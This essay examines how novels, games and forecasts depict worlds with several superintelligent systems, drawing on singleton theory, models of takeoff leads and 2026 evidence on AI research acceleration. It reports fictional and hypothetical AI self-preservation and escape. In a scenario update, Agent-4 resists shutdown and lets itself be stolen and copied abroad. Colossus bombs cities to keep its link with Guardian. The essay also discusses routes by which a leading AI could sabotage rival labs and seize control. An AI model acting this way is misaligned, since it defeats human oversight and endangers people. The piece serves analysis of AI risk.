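# How fiction and scenario writing depict futures with many superintelligent systems

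## What counts as a future with many superintelligent systems

A superintelligent system is an artificial mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In much of the writing about such systems, both fiction and research on AI risk, one of them ends up in control of the world. In a smaller body of novels, games and forecasts, several exist side by side and none rules alone. Writers who imagine several systems, unlike those who imagine a single ruler, have to explain why the strongest has not destroyed, absorbed or subdued the rest.

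Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, are a well-known example from fiction. In the Culture, a civilisation spread across the galaxy, artificial intelligences called Minds run the starships and giant habitats. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds exchange messages about an object in space that nobody understands, while some of them plot to provoke a war without telling the others. No Mind governs the rest, and whatever order exists among them depends largely on shared norms and reputation.

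In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a timeline of how that year's AI might lead to superintelligence before the decade ends. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, said that it had over a million readers within weeks of its release, and that JD Vance, the US Vice President, was one of them. The forecast follows an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, whose systems surpass their makers and eventually bargain with each other.

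Banks's Culture novels and *AI 2027* both depict several minds cleverer than any human that share a world and have the means to harm one another. Readers can examine what keeps the peace, or fails to, in the same way in both, even though Banks's Minds have had thousands of years to settle their habits and the systems in *AI 2027* have had months.

### Singletons and multipolar futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for describing these futures. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship with those powers would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a friendly machine too powerful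 for anyone to thwart. Bostrom groups them together because all of them can solve global coordination problems. A singleton can stop an arms race or a wasteful scramble to colonise space, while many independent powers may be unable to stop either even if they would all like to.

A multipolar future is one in which no single system or actor controls the world. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines it in almost the same way, as a situation in which no single agent takes over. The guide notes that predicting what a singleton (one agent in control of the world) would do mostly requires knowing its values, while predicting a multipolar future also requires knowing how the agents in it interact. Two authors who agree about every system's goals can still disagree about how those systems would interact.

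The two are connected by what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. Superintelligence alone does not guarantee one. A system can be far better than any individual human at nearly everything and still be weaker than humanity combined, or than two slightly less capable systems acting together. A holder might also decline to use the advantage, and the world would then stay multipolar for as long as the holder refrained.

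The meaning of "world" in these definitions matters particularly for fiction set in space. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies or alien civilisations are within reach, and one universe can contain several singletons if they are too far apart to affect each other. The Culture could not be a singleton, however closely its Minds agreed, because it shares its galaxy with other civilisations, some of them its technological equals.

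Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have been joining into larger units since hunter-gatherer times. *Superintelligence 17* describes the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal opponent of this view. The two positions are partly compatible, since a long multipolar period could come before an eventual singleton. Most stories and forecasts about rival systems are set in such a period.

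### Copies, factions and treaties

These definitions are hard to apply when counting copies of one system. Suppose a million copies are running at once. If every copy is committed to the same goal, and would accept its own deletion to advance it, the copies have nothing to bargain over and are, for strategic purposes, one system. Common origin does not guarantee this. Two copies might work for different owners on conflicting instructions, or diverge as they learn from different experiences. Even identical copies can be rivals from the start if each wants resources for itself, because "itself" refers to a different copy in each case. The useful test is whether a copy can hold resources of its own, choose its own aims and refuse changes to itself. A copy that can do all three is a separate party, one that can do none is part of a larger system, however clever it is, and many imagined systems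 would fall somewhere in between.

Conversely, an order can look divided and still be a singleton. In a mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) said that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind", and that a singleton could contain many independent minds. The later paper compares it to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue incompatible aims under a single state. Quarrels between sub-minds therefore do not make a future multipolar unless a faction is strong enough to secede or to block decisions at the top, because the highest agency would then have lost its power to prevent internal threats. A novel about scheming within a machine government may depict a singleton until the factions go to war, when its world becomes multipolar.

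Rivals bound by one treaty are harder to classify, because the definitions in use give different answers. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome multipolar when several superintelligences shape the future through their interactions, cooperative or hostile. A world of ten systems under a binding treaty is multipolar by that standard, but it could be a singleton under Bostrom's definition. Bostrom allows a singleton to arise without conquest, through the spread of a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can tell who keeps it, the rest do better by joining. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, its followers together make up the single agency that a singleton requires.

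Bostrom's definition serves better for studying stability, because it directs attention to enforcement. Ten systems that can each walk away from a treaty are still ten powers, and the treaty lasts while it suits them. If the arrangement can overrule any member that defects, the top-level decisions have moved to the arrangement itself. The number of systems and the existence of a highest authority are thus separate matters:

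| | No authority can overrule all others | One authority can overrule all others |
|---|---|---|
| **One superintelligent system** | Governments or firms can still check the system | The machine rules, or a world state controls it |
| **Several superintelligent systems** | Rivals balance, trade or fight | Many systems live under one enforced treaty, code or government |

Several works start in the lower left of this table and finish in the lower right. In these works, the machines stop fighting because the multipolar order ends, so the endings are not evidence that independent powers can coexist indefinitely.

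### A few powers or a vast population

The lower left cell covers very different worlds. Three superintelligent systems might divide the Earth among themselves, or there might be billions, copying and modifying themselves as fast as energy and hardware allow. The reasons for stability in one case may not apply to the other.

With a handful of systems, each has to predict what particular others will do. If the strongest of three considers attacking the weakest, its decision depends on whether the third would intervene, and the third knows this. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, suits such situations. It analyzes threats, promises and coalitions, as well as equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no party gains by changing only its own. An order among a few systems is stable if no system or group of systems expects to do better by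 breaking it.

In a vast population, hardly any individual decision matters. If one system refuses a low price or an unpleasant job, others will accept it. Economics describes what happens to prices, wages and ownership in such a population, and evolutionary theory describes which kinds of system become more common over time. *Superintelligence 17* makes forecasts of this type, in which no system plans the outcome or could stop it. If machine substitutes for human workers are cheap, regulation is light and property is secure, human wages fall to roughly what the substitutes cost, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, while the owners of capital collect nearly all income. The number of minds grows until resources run short if new minds draw their starting resources from a common pool, but this is avoidable if they have to get those resources from their parents.

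Competition in a large population does not necessarily leave only one type of system. Among animals, a predator that becomes too successful runs short of prey, and the surviving prey are those best at escaping it, so its success makes room for other ways of life. Variety among AI systems could persist in the same way. The argument fails if general intelligence is an advantage in every niche and a cleverer system can copy any strategy that a less clever one depends on. The leading system could then fill each niche with its own specialists, which would do different things but leave the decisions to the leader. It is uncertain how far general intelligence gives such an advantage, because some strategies depend on position (a president's orders carry weight that a cleverer person's would not) and extra intelligence presumably requires more resources.

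There is no sharp line between the two settings. A dozen powerful systems could each control millions of others, so analysing that world would take both game theory, for the dozen, and economics, for the millions. It still matters which setting a safeguard is meant for. The threat of retaliation works among a few powers that can recognise an attacker, but much less well in a large population, where the attacker may have copied itself, changed its name and moved elsewhere.

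### What novels, games and forecasts are for

A novelist needs conflict that readers can follow, and a mind that nothing can surprise or hurt makes a poor character. The obvious remedy is to give it equals who can deceive, outvote or hurt it. The coexistence of several superintelligent systems in a novel is therefore weak evidence that they would coexist in reality, because the author may have included them for the sake of the plot. The reasons an author gives for their coexistence deserve more attention, because one can ask whether they would apply outside the story.

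A role-playing setting such as *Eclipse Phase* (2009), a tabletop game about the survivors of an AI catastrophe, has to stay playable through many campaigns by different groups. That favours numerous factions, unresolved conflicts and dangers that leave some people alive. In the *Civilization* series of computer strategy games, a larger empire gains more cities, science and soldiers, which help it grow larger still. Designers of such games add rising upkeep costs or public unrest to slow the leader down and keep the contest open for longer.

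Narrative forecasts like *AI 2027* commit to a single dated path in which each step is supposed to follow plausibly from the one before, so an unexplained truce between rival systems is a flaw in a way it would not be in a novel. They aim to make the future concrete enough for readers to dispute it and perhaps act on it. Exploratory scenarios describe several contrasting futures, usually without predicting any of them, and planners use them to find policies that would work in all of them. A multipolar world may be included only for variety, so its inclusion doesn't indicate how likely the writers think it is.

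### Three questions for every work

Although these works differ in purpose, a reader can ask of each how its systems are related, what constrains the strongest of them, and what assumptions its timing depends on.

The relationship between the systems determines how much they have to fight over. Systems with a common ancestor may share goals, or at least understand one another well enough to make reliable promises. Systems built by hostile states may inherit the hostility, or find that they have more in common with each other than with their makers. An author who starts with all the systems as friends has largely assumed that their world will be stable.

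In a peaceful story, it can be hard to tell whether the strongest system is unable to take over or merely unwilling. It may be unable because a coalition of the others could stop it, because weapons favour the defender, or because it depends on things that only the others can supply. If it is merely unwilling, peace lasts only as long as the system's values do, so the story depicts a much more fragile order than one in which a takeover would fail.

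Timing is the assumption that fiction most often leaves unstated, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple way to make it explicit. They imagine that the first system to complete its takeoff, the passage to the point where it can act on its own and plan an attack or a defence, will try to disable any later one. Let takeoff last a time *T* for both systems, and let the second begin *L* later. If preparing an attack takes *A*, the first system can strike at *T + A*. If preparing a defence takes *D*, the second is safe from *L + T + D* onwards. The first system ends up alone if

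*A < L + D.*

The length of takeoff is not part of this condition, though it can matter indirectly, since a system that emerges from takeoff more capable will probably need less time to attack. The condition also favours the attacker, because any lead is enough to win when attack and defence take equally long. Using illustrative averages, with some uncertainty around each, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that a single survivor is almost certain with a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of a single survivor is about 0.3 percent.

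The model is crude: an attack permanently disempowers anyone without a defence and fails against anyone with one, so it covers only the first confrontation. In a story of long coexistence, the balance has to survive later confrontations too. Banks's novels begin long after any race between the first Minds could have mattered, so they avoid the problem of the initial lead, while the plot of *AI 2027* depends on a lead of months. Leads could matter again even after a balance has settled. If machine researchers work thousands of times faster than human ones, a power only days ahead might complete a decisive new weapon before its rivals had started on theirs, unless spying and copying had sped up by as much.

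## How several systems come to exist at once

A race between several AI projects may produce only one superintelligent system, because the first to arrive may stop the others from being finished. Whether it can do so depends largely on how long it has to become stronger and use that strength to take control before the next system arrives. Many systems can exist only if that time is too short or the first system doesn't use it to stop the others.

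### The length of takeoff and the gap between projects

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the gap between the leading project and its closest follower. Based on earlier races for strategically important technologies, such as atomic bombs and satellites, he expects that gap to be between a few months and a few years. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish takeoff before the second begins, and its system will have no superintelligent rival for a while. If takeoff lasts decades, many projects will go through it together, possibly without any getting far enough ahead to overpower the rest. If takeoff lasts months or a few years, it is about as long as the gap, so either outcome is possible.

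Bostrom's view looks inconsistent with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition for a single survivor, *A < L + D*, which doesn't include the length of takeoff. They differ in what they assume about a system that has nearly finished takeoff. Suppose takeoff lasts ten years and the second project is two months behind. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the second system has no defence until it finishes takeoff and prepares one, so a quick enough attack still leaves one survivor. On Bostrom's view, the second system is almost as capable as the first when the first finishes, and could presumably defend itself. Bostrom's assumption seems more realistic for a long takeoff, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's seems more realistic for one lasting a few weeks, because a two-month lag might then separate a superintelligence from a system not much better than its human makers.

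### What a lead is worth

A simple formula shows how far ahead a given lead puts the leader. Suppose each project's capability doubles every *d* months, and the follower repeats the leader's progress *L* months later. At time *t* the leader has reached 2^(*t/d*) times its starting level and the follower 2^((*t − L*)/*d*), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L/d*).

The leader therefore escapes its rivals only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead.

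| Capability doubles every | Factor with a one-month lead | Factor with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| Month | 2 | 64 |
| Week | about 20 | about 70 million |

With yearly doubling, even a six-month lead leaves the two projects close to equal. With weekly doubling, a one-month lead is probably enough to make the follower irrelevant. The middle row is harder to judge, because a factor of 2 is a clear advantage over one rival, but two such rivals acting together match the leader if capabilities simply add up. In strategy games with several human players, the weaker ones usually combine in this way against whoever is pulling ahead.

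The formula no longer contains the elapsed time *t*, so two projects that double monthly and start a month apart differ by a factor of 2 in both the first year and the tenth. The absolute difference between them grows enormously, but so do the follower's means of defending itself. Under steady exponential growth, then, a lead that is not decisive at the start does not become decisive over time.

The factor by which the leader is ahead of the follower increases only if growth accelerates, so that each doubling takes less time than the last and the leader is always doubling faster than the follower. The acceleration also has to come from each project's own progress. If a better chip reaches every project on the same day, they all speed up together and the factor doesn't change.

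### Returns to self-improvement

Whether growth accelerates depends on how much a system gains from being better at improving itself. One can model this by making the speed of improvement proportional to current capability raised to a power *p*. If *p* is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, which produces the steady doubling assumed above.

If *p* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so a fixed lead in months becomes an ever larger lead in capability. With *p* = 2, capability would in principle become infinite at some date, though in practice growth would reach a physical limit shortly before then. A leader one month ahead would be about 1.08 times as capable as its rival when the leader is a year from that date, twice as capable when it is a month away, and more than 5 times as capable when it is a week away. The race would therefore look close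 until quite late.

If *p* is less than 1, followers catch up in relative terms. For example, if *p* = ½ and projects start from almost nothing, capability grows with the square of time. A project that starts one month after the leader has a quarter of the leader's capability when the leader is two months in, and 84 percent when the leader is a year in.

The evidence on *p* is circumstantial and leans towards diminishing returns. Developers of large language models have to multiply their training resources to get each equal step of improvement. Progress in AI has also been fairly steady over periods in which money, chips and researchers all grew quickly, which suggests that the field needed growing inputs to keep its pace. But these observations come mostly from research by humans. An AI system might improve in ways that a company cannot, such as learning new skills while it works or rewriting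 the ordinary software around its trained network without training a new one, though nobody knows how far such improvements can go.

Early accounts of self-improving machines often assumed that each doubling would take hours or even seconds, because a processor performs billions of steps a second. Today's large models are much slower than this suggests, because they need a vast number of steps to produce each fragment of a word. Training their replacements takes even longer. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs.

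### What the formula leaves out

Progress comes in steps because training runs are long, but the formula assumes a smooth curve. Suppose two companies each finish a new generation every three months and one is a month ahead. The leader then has the newer generation for one month in three, and the companies are level for the other two. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily shorten the cycle, since new chips, buildings and power supplies take months or years to build.

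A leading system would also need time to turn its ability into power, and some routes are much faster than others. If it broke into a rival laboratory's computers, it could delete the rival's models or secretly introduce errors that spoiled the next one, perhaps within days. A physical attack on the people who run the rival project would probably take weeks or months to prepare. Gaining enough political influence to have competitors banned would take longer still, because elections and legislation follow their own schedules. Buying up the world's chips would also be slow, particularly if several competitors sold products nearly as good as the leader's. If the lead is a month or two, sabotage by computer is the main route that is fast enough, and the number of superintelligent systems may then depend on how well the second and third laboratories protect their machines.

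A follower that steals the leader's newest model starts from where the leader was, so theft can shrink a six-month lead to days without the follower doing any research. Followers can also catch up, more slowly, by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers and using the models it releases. A project can therefore have a large lead by the formula and still struggle to keep it.

### How stories and scenarios arrange it

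In *Reign of Steel* (1997), David Pulver's setting for the GURPS role-playing game, one computer becomes conscious and awakens others, which later divide the Earth by treaty. A system might do this if it needed help against humanity, but it would be giving up its lead and creating the only beings able to threaten it. Gatlen's response to *AI 2027* raises a similar doubt about that forecast, in which a system called Agent-4 builds a more powerful successor within about a month. Gatlen thinks Agent-4 would stall until it could be sure that the successor shared its goals, and gives a 7.4 percent chance that it could solve that problem well enough in time. Awakening unfamiliar machines would be even riskier, so this origin requires a first machine that is desperate, careless or unusually trusting.

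In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), two states build such systems in parallel. The United States hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer, which soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and the two machines eventually merge. Parallel projects are plausible when two governments have the same fears, similar scientists and spies in each other's laboratories. It is less plausible that they would finish at almost the same time, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Jones's version is still more robust than it looks, because each machine controls a nuclear arsenal from its first day and can use it to deter a more intelligent rival. A moderate difference in intelligence would therefore not have let one defeat the other.

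Even over the thousands of years behind Banks's Minds, time alone would not have made rivals equal. On the formula above, a 20-fold lead under steady doubling is still 20-fold after a millennium. Time narrows the gap if returns diminish, or if technology has a ceiling that latecomers can also reach. Banks's galaxy seems to have something like a ceiling, since several old civilisations have reached about the same level. His starting point is therefore consistent, but it rests on an assumption about the limits of technology that rarely comes up in the plots.

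*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. First, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind it at the start of 2027. Second, Agent-4 resists being shut down. China's DeepCent starts more than six months behind. Nearly everything else is what the author, with advice from the original team, thought would follow from those changes.

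OpenBrain pulls further ahead over the summer, partly because Elaris at first rejects a method of reasoning that is efficient but makes misbehaviour harder to catch. NeuroMorph and Elaris then merge. Meanwhile, DeepCent catches up by stealing OpenBrain's Agent-2 and retraining it as Deep-1. In September, Agent-4 expects its makers to discover that it has its own goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it too. The US government later orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4 and sells most of the company's computing power to Elaris, but copies of Agent-4 have already escaped to other countries.

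The scenario ends with three systems bargaining with one another: Elaris's Elara-3, China's Deep-2 and the fugitive Agent-4. Only Elara-3 came out of the close race that the scenario was written to explore. The other two descend from OpenBrain's models, Deep-2 through theft and Agent-4 through escape. Leaks therefore contribute at least as much as short leads to the existence of several systems here, and that seems a more believable origin than three companies reaching superintelligence at the same time.

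### Why *AI 2027* has a Chinese rival and no American ones

The extra companies in the 2026 scenario address a complaint readers had made about the original, *AI 2027*, which leaves OpenBrain's American competitors in the background although several real companies were near the front when it appeared. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, replied to such criticism in a passage that Gatlen quotes. He wrote that most industries have a technological leader, even if its lead is only a few months, and that he and his co-authors expected an intelligence explosion fast enough to turn "a small calendar lead" into a large difference in ability.

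That answer, in the bottom row of the table, is reasonable within the story. By September 2027 OpenBrain's systems make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a competitor one month behind is more than four years behind at the old pace. Gatlen objects that if a lag of a few months is enough to exclude Anthropic or Google DeepMind, it should exclude DeepCent as well.

A partial defence of *AI 2027* is that DeepCent doesn't rely on its own research. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in early 2027, and the Chinese government concentrates much of the country's computing power in one project. In one of the two endings, the US government also takes computing power from the other American companies and gives it to OpenBrain, so those companies disappear because of a political decision as well as because they fell behind.

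Gatlen still offers three reasons to expect a closer race among American companies. Competitors can study OpenBrain's released models and perhaps hire its staff or read its papers. Elite researchers are scarce, and even a rich company can't quickly find many more. Companies like Google and Meta also have enough political influence to resist a forced merger. The first reason is the most damaging to *AI 2027*, because the scenario relies on leaks to keep DeepCent in the race. Knowledge would presumably spread at least as easily between companies in San Francisco as it does to China. The second reason weakens as AI takes over the research, since copies of a model aren't scarce in the way that elite researchers are.

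Gatlen also points out that a system can be much less intelligent than its rival and still be dangerous to it. DeepCent's AI might persuade China to threaten American laboratories or bomb their data centres. This is perhaps the best justification for keeping DeepCent while dropping the American companies, since DeepCent has a nuclear-armed state behind it and the American companies have no state of their own. But then the balance depends on China's weapons and no longer on the small calendar lead that Alexander's reply relied on.

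*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that plausible scenarios with short timelines generally lean towards a single centre of control. This may be partly because an author who needs superintelligence within two or three years usually has to assume very fast growth, which makes small leads decisive.

### The state of the race in late 2026

A close race looks like a better assumption in 2026 than one dominant company. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), compared developers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Nostalgebraist attributes this to OpenAI speeding up and overtaking everyone else. Anthropic had no such change until late 2025, when its pace roughly doubled, and it has since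 caught up and moved to the front. Each company appears to have sped up once, by a similar amount, at a different time.

That history suggests that several systems will exist at once. If leads compounded, OpenBrain's real counterpart in 2024 should have become harder to catch, but another company caught it. The public record does not show the present lead in months, though, and it may be misleading, because a company's lead depends more on the models it keeps for its own researchers than on those it sells. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest that its pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, while its unreleased models show a clear acceleration.

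The fullest evidence on that acceleration comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

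Doubling the pace of progress halves the doubling time, which squares the leader's advantage in the formula. A factor of 1.06 becomes 1.12, which hardly matters, while a factor of 2 becomes 4 and a factor of 20 becomes 400. The assessment therefore points towards fewer systems, but how strongly depends on how fast progress already was and whether competitors have also sped up. When models from other developers are included, METR's estimate falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR saw two possible explanations for the difference, that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests. If the difference is real, Anthropic is both ahead of its competitors and improving faster, and its lead will grow for as long as it stays faster.

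METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes that part of its lead is knowledge its competitors could use. Such a lead can be large, but one theft or a few resignations could end it.

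### Whether the acceleration will compound

A single doubling of the pace of AI progress matters much less than whether further doublings follow. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers for the pace to double. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in pace, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra raises the estimate for today to around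 10. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

If better models keep multiplying research labour like this, *p* could be above 1, and Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same calculation *p* might not be above 1, because when experiments are half of the input, a tenfold increase in labour speeds up discovery only about threefold, and part of that gain is offset as ideas become harder to find.

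Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI's improvement of AI can accelerate even with computing power held fixed, which is almost exactly the question the formula depends on. Davidson concludes that a doubling of pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would limit progress almost at once, but not the more plausible view that it would do so later. After the assessment, Davidson moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

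According to nostalgebraist, there may be no feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 resembles OpenAI's in 2024, which came with the large-scale use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make models reason, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. If so, each company has had a one-time gain, doubling times will settle down again and leads will stay roughly constant. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which is evidence against this, but outsiders cannot check its reasons because Anthropic removed them.

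### OpenAI's loss data

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss raises the same problem. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. The logarithmic measure they used fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

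Taken at face value, this is the strongest sign of acceleration at any of the leading companies, and it would favour whoever is ahead. gw thinks a more ordinary explanation should be considered first. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of research. OpenAI could then apply computing power that it had not been able to use well before. If so, the drop shows OpenAI catching up to where it should have been, and the steep slope will not last. Bursts of catching up at Anthropic in late 2025 and at OpenAI in 2026 would fit a race in which no company pulls far ahead.

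The broader capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also omits the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, but the two companies measure loss on different data. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, so they do not show which company is ahead.

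In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accepts that releasing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. According to Kaplan, the proposal is for each company to stop at common limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. A leader that waits at such a limit loses some of its lead while the others approach it. Limits meant to allow time for safety research would therefore also make it more likely that several companies reach superintelligence at around the same time.

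## Stories in which rival systems fight, merge or are overrun

Several systems that emerge together may not stay separate for long. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, two of them become a single power soon after they meet. In C. Robert Cargill's *Sea of Rust* (2017), more than ten fight until two remain, and in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), one starts killing and enslaving the others. The novels make quite different assumptions about why independent minds can't coexist. *AGI Battle Royale*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in general terms that early AI systems would have to fight one another.

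### Two machines become one

In Jones's novel, the American government gives Colossus irreversible control of its missiles because it expects an unemotional computer to keep the peace better than people do. After Colossus detects Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, both machines ask for a direct link and both governments agree. The machines begin with mathematics but are soon exchanging theories that no human can follow, and the alarmed leaders cut the link. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the governments restore the link. The leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

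Under ordinary nuclear deterrence, a missile heading for the Soviet Union should have turned Guardian against Colossus, but Guardian supports Colossus instead. Jones seems to assume that neither machine is loyal to its country and that both care about the same task, preventing war. They therefore have little reason to stay separate. By merging, each gets rid of the only other arsenal that could destroy it and the risk that the other machine's makers will one day reprogram that machine. Neither gives up anything as long as the combined machine keeps their shared goal. If each had wanted its own side to win, they would have had to negotiate terms first.

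Distrust between Colossus and Guardian, or a government override, could have prevented their merger without any invented physics. The machines can check each other's mathematical proofs without trusting each other, but they can't check a promise not to fire that way. The plot still moves quickly from shared mathematics to joint command, and the governments choose not to keep a way to overrule the machines. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, later conspires with Guardian's creator to disable warheads during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates a tampered warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. Since a computer built to defend America is now using Soviet weapons against an American city, the two systems can hardly be counted as separate powers.

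### Conquest that pays for itself

When *Sea of Rust* opens, robots have already exterminated humanity. The last human died 15 years earlier, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book. *Paul Di Filippo reviews C. Robert Cargill* (2017) describes how huge, immobile AIs in mainframes then captured free robots and used them as "facets", mobile extensions of themselves. More than ten of these One World Intelligences (OWIs) once existed, including ZEUS, EINSTEIN and FENRIS, and they fought swift, brutal wars against each other, according to Outlaw Poetry's *Sea of Rust*. The two survivors, VIRGIL and CISSUS, are now fighting over North America, and the territory that neither controls shrinks every year.

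In *Sea of Rust*, an independent robot can submit to the One World Intelligences (OWIs), die or run. Those who run set up new societies in other cities, until the OWIs come for those too, according to the Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Reads; Sea of Rust, by C. Robert Cargill* (2018). The last of them are holding out around the old industrial Midwest, where the main character, Brittle, lives by scavenging parts from dead and dying machines.

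An OWI that captures a free robot gains a body and keeps its rival from getting it. Free robots are also running out, so if one OWI holds back, its rival will take the rest. The larger question is why the wars among ten or more OWIs didn't end with several survivors too exhausted to keep fighting.

In a model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant as they fight, provided that every unit can fire at any enemy and the sides are equally skilled. Suppose three minds have 120, 100 and 100 robots. If the largest wipes out one of the others, it finishes with about 66, because 120² − 100² is about 66². The third mind, which stayed out of the fight, still has 100 and can now destroy the winner, so the largest should leave its neighbours alone. But if the largest mind can convert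 the robots it defeats, it needs to convert only a little over a third of them to finish with more than 100, and then it can beat the third mind too.

Coexistence ends in this world because Cargill assumes that captured robots will work for their new owner, apparently with little trouble. A victory can therefore leave the winner stronger than before the war, whereas human conquerors have usually had to garrison what they took. If facets needed guarding, or arrived with hidden instructions from their previous owner, the fighting might well have stopped with five or six OWIs left.

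VIRGIL and CISSUS are restrained only by each other, and this restraint is weaker than it was when there were ten minds. Among many powers, the victim of an attack may find allies, and bystanders can take advantage of a weakened winner. Now only the free robots could do either, and they are few and prey on each other for spare parts. The minds' immobility presumably makes this worse, because a mind that cannot move its mainframe may lose everything in one successful raid, which gives an equally strong enemy a reason to raid first.

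### A conqueror and the law that stops it

Vinge divides the galaxy into regions called the Zones of Thought, each with physical laws that limit how intelligent anything there can be. Minds of any kind barely function in the Unthinking Depths around the galactic centre. Earth lies further out, in the Slow Zone, where people can think but AI and faster-than-light travel are "just flat out impossible" (*A Finite Future*, 2011). Both work in the Beyond, though machines there are only about as intelligent as humans. Superintelligent beings called Powers live in the outermost region, the Transcend.

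Most Powers leave the rest of the galaxy alone, perhaps because they don't stay interested long enough to build empires among lesser minds. Few communicate with the Beyond for more than five or ten years before they lose interest, turn into something else or die. A Power called Old One has lasted eleven years.

The Blight is the exception, and the characters call it a Perversion, which Strange Horizons explains as a Power that turns its attention back to the galaxy with malign intent. Human researchers wake it by accident in an archive billions of years old. Clute (2020), in an introduction to the novel, describes its only goal as transfiguring the entire galaxy. It takes over whole civilisations, brainwashes their people and seizes their archives. It also launches a surprise attack on Relay, a communications hub, and kills Old One, which had gone there to learn about the Blight and the humans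 who released it.

The Blight strikes first, eliminating a Power that was investigating it and crippling a network its other enemies could have used to organise. Like Cargill's OWIs, it gains from conquest, since every civilisation it captures provides ships and crews for capturing the next. The plantlike Skroderiders are especially vulnerable because they all depend on mechanical carts of the same ancient design, which the Blight can use to control them. Their numbers don't protect them, since the same attack works on every Skroderider.

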